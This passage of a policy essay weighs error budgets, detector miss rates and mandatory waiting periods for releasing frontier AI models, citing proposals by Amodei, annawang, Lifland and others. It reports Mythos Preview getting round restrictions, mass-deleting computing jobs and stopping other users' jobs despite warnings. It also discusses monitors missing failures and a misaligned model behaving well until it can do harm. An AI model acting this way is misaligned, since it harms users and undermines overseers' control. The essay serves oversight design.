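| 60 in an hour | 2% | Call the engineer on duty, who can suspend the agents or tools involved |
| 150 in six hours | 5% | The same |
| 300 in three days | 10% | Investigate on the next working day |
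| More than 600 from one incident | Over 20% | Hold a written review and give the correction top priority |
| More than 3,000 in 30 days | Over 100% | Restrict the current model and hold back the next one |

If there are only about two dishonest acts a day, people can and should read every one. The count can also serve as an alarm. With an average of two a day, seven or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 220, so seven in a day would justify suspending the agents involved. If a model showed no dishonesty before release, even one confirmed case is a sign that the tests missed something. If agents planted even one vulnerability outside the test environment, the developer would stop them immediately.

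Halting releases improves reliability less for a model than for an online service. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a service that stops changing usually becomes more reliable. A model that breaks rules at twice the permitted rate will continue to do so during the halt, and its failure count will stay over the allowance. So the developer also has to either restrict the current model, for instance by requiring a person to approve certain actions, or return users to an earlier version.

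The exemption for urgent fixes should cover only a corrected version of the same model, with no new abilities and no wider access. Otherwise, a company could describe any new model as better aligned and release it as a fix for the old one. Anthropic, for example, called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by almost every measure.

### How much longer to work on the next model

When a model exceeds its failure budget, the developer needs evidence that the next one shows the same fault less often. How long gathering it takes depends on how rare the fault has to be. The 35-day schedule in the section on testing time included seven days for testing the corrected version. Suppose a restricted group of staff produces 50,000 monitored completions on each of those days, or 350,000 in total.

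If the true rate were at the limit of one in 10,000, the developer would expect 35 attempts to get round restrictions in that sample. If it finds 25 or fewer, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. The developer can gather the extra evidence within the seven days, so the period stays at 35 days.

The limit for dishonest acts is one in 500,000. By the rule of three, the developer needs 1.5 million completions without a case, which would take 30 days. The whole period would grow from 35 days to 58. It would be about as long whether the old model had committed 61 dishonest acts in a month or 600, although a larger excess would probably mean more work on the cause.

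A developer could shorten the 30 days by letting more staff use the model, but this would expose more people and systems to it before the evidence was complete. Simulated sessions would be safer but less realistic.

The team building the next model would then have a strong reason to care how the current one behaves, just as Google's developers have a reason to keep their service reliable. The team would also benefit from a low failure count, even if it was inaccurate.

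### Failures that nobody counts

A better detector finds more failures and so uses up the budget faster. A team that wants to release its next model therefore gains by keeping a poor detector.

Anthropic reports that its monitors caught most of the misbehaviour in its tests, but the share varied widely between tests. The full monitoring process also failed to alert researchers to two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Bajaj examined 36 verifiable public incidents involving AI systems and classified 53% as silent, meaning people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual checks. The true share is probably higher, because failures that nobody discovered can't appear in a public record.

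A developer can estimate how many failures its detectors miss by planting known failures among ordinary records and counting how many the detectors find. Anthropic did this on a small scale, and its process found most of the planted failures. The estimate is more precise when more failures are planted. A detector that finds four out of five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, while finding 80 out of 100 narrows the range to between 71% and 87%.

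The developer can then correct its counts for the cases the detector misses. If the detector finds 80% of cases, 80 detected attempts probably mean about 100 real ones. To support the same claim about dishonesty, the developer would need about 1.9 million clean completions instead of 1.5 million, and the example period would grow again, from 58 days to 66. Someone outside the team that wants the release should choose the planted cases.

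False alarms are a problem too. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, and researchers reviewed roughly 50 of the most concerning records by hand each week. At the same rate, a million completions a day would produce 10,000 flags. The developer would need automatic filters to narrow these down and people to check a random sample of what the filters discarded.

### Failures that come together

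The budget is easiest to interpret when failures are independent, but a model's failures often share a cause. Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when staff had given it too little access for its task, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. A broken permissions system could therefore cause hundreds of attempts in an afternoon, even though the model had not changed.

Grouping failures by cause helps, as do the burn-rate alarms, which go off quickly during a burst of failures. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so one unfamiliar situation could produce the same fault in all of them. If every completion failed, the 30-day budget of 3,000 failures would last just over four minutes. Months of low counts would also be weak evidence that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model could behave well until it had a good opportunity to do harm.

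Attackers make the count still harder to interpret, because they can exploit a newly found weakness thousands of times in a day. If a spent budget delays a company's next model, a rival or a protester could also provoke failures on purpose. Thurgood doesn't count errors caused by security testers as a reason for compulsory reliability work, and an AI developer could similarly ignore failures caused by its own testers. It shouldn't ignore real attacks, because a successful one does the same harm whatever the motive. But it would do better to handle misuse outside the budget, by judging its safeguards on how hard they are to defeat.

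### Fewer failures that do more damage

Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model and probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Users give a more capable model harder tasks and more access, and they watch it less closely. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, the model stopped all similar jobs, including other users' jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful.

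A simple count would record this as one failure. If a new model failed half as often as the old one but did five times as much damage each time, the count would fall by half while total damage rose to two and a half times its previous level.

Weighting failures by severity is the obvious remedy, but Bajaj's weights differ too little to reflect how bad the worst failures are. One critical failure counts only as much as six minor ones, and a developer with a budget of 3,000 points could have 1,000 critical failures before it had to stop. The weights would have to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands to reflect the difference between a needless refusal and the loss of a company's data. For harms that nobody should accept even once, a separate rule that stops the model after one case is clearer than a very large weight.

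Separate budgets for different uses would also help. Google warns that when engineers combine several small services into one measure, the complete failure of one of them may not look significant. A single budget for agents and chat could hide failures in the same way. If agents handle 1% of a developer's traffic and misbehave in one completion in 100, they add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. An agent with access to a company's servers needs its own budget, much stricter than the one for a chatbot that recommends films.

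A budget set as a percentage allows more failures as use grows. The limit of 0.01% would permit 100 attempts to get round restrictions a day at one million daily completions, but 1,000 at ten million. That is reasonable for a website, because each user's chance of seeing an error stays the same. When failures can harm other people, the total matters too, so the developer should also cap the number of failures and lower the permitted rate as use grows.

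## Whether to require a minimum number of days

Exit criteria and error budgets let a developer release a model as soon as it has enough evidence. A waiting period also requires a minimum number of days to pass, whatever the tests show. Few existing rules set such a minimum for public release. Most of the recent proposals would instead delay a developer's own use of a new model, especially its use in building the next one.

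### The case for a minimum

A minimum number of days is much harder to argue with than a test result. Managers who want to launch can reinterpret a vague criterion, excuse a borderline failure or give too little weight to testers' doubts, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update in April 2025. Outsiders can also check fairly easily that a developer waited, because they need only two dates and proof of which version it tested. METR's reviewers, by contrast, needed Anthropic's internal risk report to judge the company's argument about misalignment.

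Investors add to the pressure to launch. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, and the shares briefly fell below their initial price of $83, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company chose a 14-day wait although its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 days, and the article treats that choice as a sign of the pressure to launch.

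A rule that applies to every company reduces how much each one loses by being cautious. Suppose two companies can each launch now or spend four more weeks on alignment work that would save them 20 (in any currency) by preventing faults. If both wait, each gains 20, and if both launch now, neither gains anything. If only one waits, it loses customers worth 50 to the other, for a net loss of 30 after the savings from preventing faults. Each company therefore does better by launching now, whatever the other does, because it gains 50 instead of 20 if its rival waits and avoids the loss of 30 if its rival launches. Without a rule, both launch and gain nothing, whereas a four-week minimum lets each gain 20 without having to trust the other.

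Amodei thinks good practices can also spread without a rule. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that other companies become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have cited it. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt. But a company that copied a 60-day wait would give up two months of its best model's help with research with each release, and losing a few candidates seems unlikely to outweigh that.

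The other main argument for a minimum is that some faults take time to appear. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model for real work. A longer wait helps only if people use the model during it, and it helps more the more they use it. If a restricted group of staff produces 50,000 monitored completions a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 500,000 completions has about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day. The chance rises to 75% within 14 days and 99.8% within 60.

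annawang suggests that waits may need to lengthen as models improve. More capable models may have problems that are hard to find quickly, such as those that arise when many agents work together, during very long tasks, or when a model keeps memories from earlier work.

### The case against

A waiting period alone doesn't make a developer do any work. A company could leave a model untouched for 60 days and then release it without further testing. Managers might also treat the last day of the wait as permission to release, even if the model hadn't met its exit criteria.

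A delay can be productive if a company has a reason to use it. Amodei says the delay to pretraining helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number alone isn't a measure of how serious they were. Anthropic chose that delay because it wanted to do the work. If a company treated a required wait as a formality, a regulator would also have to specify the work, such as outside testing of the exact version due for release.

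When the wait starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If the count starts with the first testable version, a developer can register an unfinished model early and make large changes just before release. If every change restarts the count, the rule would discourage alignment work, because a developer that fixes a fault on day 18 of a 20-day wait must wait another 20 days.

annawang mentions a third possibility, which is to start from any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the developer eventually deploys. Someone would then have to judge how similar is similar enough. A simpler compromise would be a full wait for a new model and a much shorter one, perhaps five days, for a correction to it. The developer would repeat the most important tests during those five days.

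The starting point also determines whether a minimum delays careful developers more than careless ones. A 28-day minimum that began with the first testable version would not delay the careful developer in the earlier 35-day schedule, while a rival that planned to release after 7 days would have to wait another 21. But if corrections restart the count, the careful developer's 28 days begin again when it saves the corrected version on day 25, so it can't release the model until day 53, while a rival that corrects nothing can release on day 28.

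Competitors not bound by a required minimum can use the waiting period to catch up. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, responds that the United States' main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a research lead of a few months. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more of the research, extra computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong, for instance if China pooled its computing power and American companies didn't, or if export controls failed.

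A slowdown in the United States could also slow Chinese companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. These arguments are more convincing for waits of a few weeks than for a pause of several years, during which a rival could build more computing power.

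Another drawback of delaying only public release is that it widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else knows about. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, opposes such delays unless the company also slows its development and internal use. It argues that a misaligned model doing a company's research could pass its goals on to its successors. The decisive mistake would then have happened inside the company, months before a model capable of taking control reached the public. The delay would also give the public and outside safety researchers less chance to understand the technology and respond to it.

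The essay concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the near term, and it calls the help that public models give to rival developers "plausibly the biggest downside" of releasing them. The first concession matters a great deal because a pre-release period is partly meant to stop strangers from getting help with weapons. The essay makes a better case for also delaying internal use than for shortening the wait before public release.

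### What each proposal would delay

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The wait would not apply to release, so under this rule alone a company could sell the model to customers on the day it finished training and let its staff use it for anything except building better models.

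Anthropic's 14-day version, which Amodei calls an experiment, has the same scope. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The company can still use the model to study safety or repair its security. Because the 14 days start "after training", the commitment might not cover the use of unfinished models. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview for weeks while the company was still changing the model's training.

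annawang's rule is broader, because it would block all internal use except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. The rule would cover a whole model family as soon as any one of its checkpoints was capable enough to qualify, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Developers could keep training a checkpoint during its wait, partly because annawang expects a ban on training to lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

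The longest of these waits is nine months, which Lifland and colleagues tentatively proposed in August 2026. Under their proposal, only models trained at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research.

| Proposal | Minimum wait | When it starts | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | Research to make future models more capable |
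| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | The same research, at every frontier company |
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When the auditor receives the checkpoint's fingerprint | All internal use except safety testing |
| Lifland and colleagues | 9 months | After training | All AI research |
| Patel | 60 or 90 days | Public release | Use in building a more capable model |

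None of these waits would by itself postpone public release. Patel's wait is 90 days in his essay and 60 days in AdamYedidia's summary of the essay. It might even lead a company to release its model sooner, because the count would start only when the model was released.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by burdening their smaller competitors. The charge is more plausible for other parts of the plan, such as mandatory outside testing, because large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than start-ups can. The waiting period would mostly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a smaller company with a weaker model might not have to wait at all. Still, Anthropic would benefit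 if its closest competitors had to adopt a delay it had already planned for, so Congress shouldn't rely on Anthropic alone to decide which models the rule covers.

### How much time a wait would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long these waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are fairly short because the company continues its research with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly less capable than its newest one.

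A simplified calculation shows how this works. If a company does research r times as fast with a new model as with the old one, a wait of L days costs it

L(1 − 1/r)

days of progress. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. A 14-day wait costs it less than five. The company loses this time again with every new model, which is how the total delay can exceed the length of a single wait.

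Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates for two earlier milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. He assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. A real rule would probably cover only larger improvements and so cause less delay. The estimates are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

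For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their computers, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The paper roughly estimates the effect of a 15% cap starting in January 2027.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
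|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
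| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates for waiting periods agree well, but they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by Lifland's organisation. If the model overestimates how useful slightly older AI is for research, all the estimates are too low.

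Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time, and their figures support this. Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

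In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, and that no progress happens during each wait. The six waits would then delay that point by 84 days. If research instead continued during each wait at two-thirds of the new model's speed, as in the simplified calculation, the delay would be only about 28 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course for catastrophe should unconditionally take any chance to delay it.

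That is a fair criticism of the 14 days as a way of slowing AI down. But a wait can also give testers time to examine a model before it helps build the next one, and the total delay to superintelligence is a poor measure of that benefit. By the end of day 14 in the earlier 35-day schedule, the expert red-teamers have finished, the restricted staff group has four days of long tasks left, and nobody has begun correcting the faults. Fourteen days would be enough for a first look at the model. Sixty days would be enough for the whole schedule, even if a failed round of tests extended it to 49 days.

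### What laws and standards require now

The clearest figure in a public standard is 20 business days, or four weeks if there are no holidays. The European Union's code of practice, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and companies choose whether to sign the code. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". Both figures are for the time an evaluation needs, so a developer could meet either one without delaying its release if it gave evaluators an early enough version.

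Few of the releases with published dates would have met a strict four-week minimum between outside access and release. GPT-5 would have met it exactly. Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 21 days or give the UK AI Security Institute access that much sooner. Opus 4.5 would have missed the minimum by 17 days, counting from the start of the institute's tests, and Opus 4.6 by 16 days, counting from Apollo's first checkpoint.

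The state laws mainly require documents. California's SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a report describing its assessments of catastrophic risk, its test results and the role of outside evaluators. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, New York's RAISE Act has the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027. A developer could comply with either law after a week of testing if it described the testing honestly.

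The deadlines in these laws apply after something has gone wrong. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a company had skipped steps in its own safety framework, but perhaps only after the company had released several models.

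The US government's arrangements also set no minimum. In August 2024, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic that it would receive major new models before and after release. The announcement didn't specify how many days before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for models with strong cybersecurity abilities. CBCF's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary of the order, explains that a developer may ask the government to assess whether a model meets a classified threshold.

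Under the executive order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. All three figures are upper limits, so a developer that gave the government access for two days would still meet the order's terms. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

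In practice, the government has had more influence than the order suggests. OpenAI, for example, limited its release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The administration finished its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the system as de facto licensing and noted that it was still unclear which models were covered. Developers can't plan around a wait whose length and conditions are secret, and the public can't check whether the government treats companies equally.

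| Rule | Status | What it requires or recommends | Minimum number of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Companies choose whether to sign | Enough time for model evaluations | 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Enough time for outside evaluations | 20 business days, often, for substantially novel systems |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published report before release | None |
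| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | A published report before release | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Early government access | None, and at most 30 days |

### Evidence from software teams

Software companies have also tried to prevent failures by slowing changes down, with disappointing results. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys people who build and operate software. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* found that organisations were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if major changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. It also found no evidence that more formal approval reduced the share of changes that failed. These are survey results, so the link between approvals and low performance may arise partly because poor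 performance leads companies to add approvals.

DORA recommends releasing changes in small batches instead. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, a release with 30 changes has a 45% chance of containing at least one, and engineers then have 30 places to look for it. DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption came with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery. The researchers suspected that AI was leading developers to make larger changes.

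Netflix had similar trouble with deployment freezes, in which a company stops all changes after a failure or before a big event. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026) describes a talk by two Netflix employees, Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan. A freeze leaves known bugs in place and delays security patches, and when it ends, the postponed changes all reach users at once. Netflix replaced its blanket freezes with controls that depend on how important a service is, how much damage a failure could do and how well engineers have tested the change. Teams can bypass a restriction for a low-risk change, and the company records each bypass. The description contains no failure rates from before and after the switch, so it is better evidence about the drawbacks of freezes than about how well the new system works.

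DORA's result on approvals is a good reason to avoid a waiting period in which no testing happens. A board that knows little about a change can delay it without making it safer, and so can a required number of days. The result is much weaker evidence about waits that include real testing, or about catastrophic harms. DORA mostly measures failures that teams notice and repair, often by returning to the previous version.

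The problem of large batches does carry over. If every update to a model required a 60-day wait, a developer would save up improvements and release them together. Testers would find it harder to trace a new fault to its cause, and the public would face larger jumps in capability. annawang's rule would reduce this problem by exempting small updates. A developer couldn't avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into many small ones, because the rule compares each new checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so the small improvements would add up.

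Netflix's point about postponed repairs applies only partly. While a new model waits, the old one keeps running, and the developer can still fix its classifiers or restrict its tools. But sometimes the new model is the repair, because it misbehaves less often. annawang would let an auditor approve early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency, for example when a harmful model is causing damage and the new one could counter it. For less urgent cases, a regulator could copy Netflix and vary the wait with the risk. A correction that adds no new abilities might need five days, while a model close to a dangerous capability threshold might need 60.
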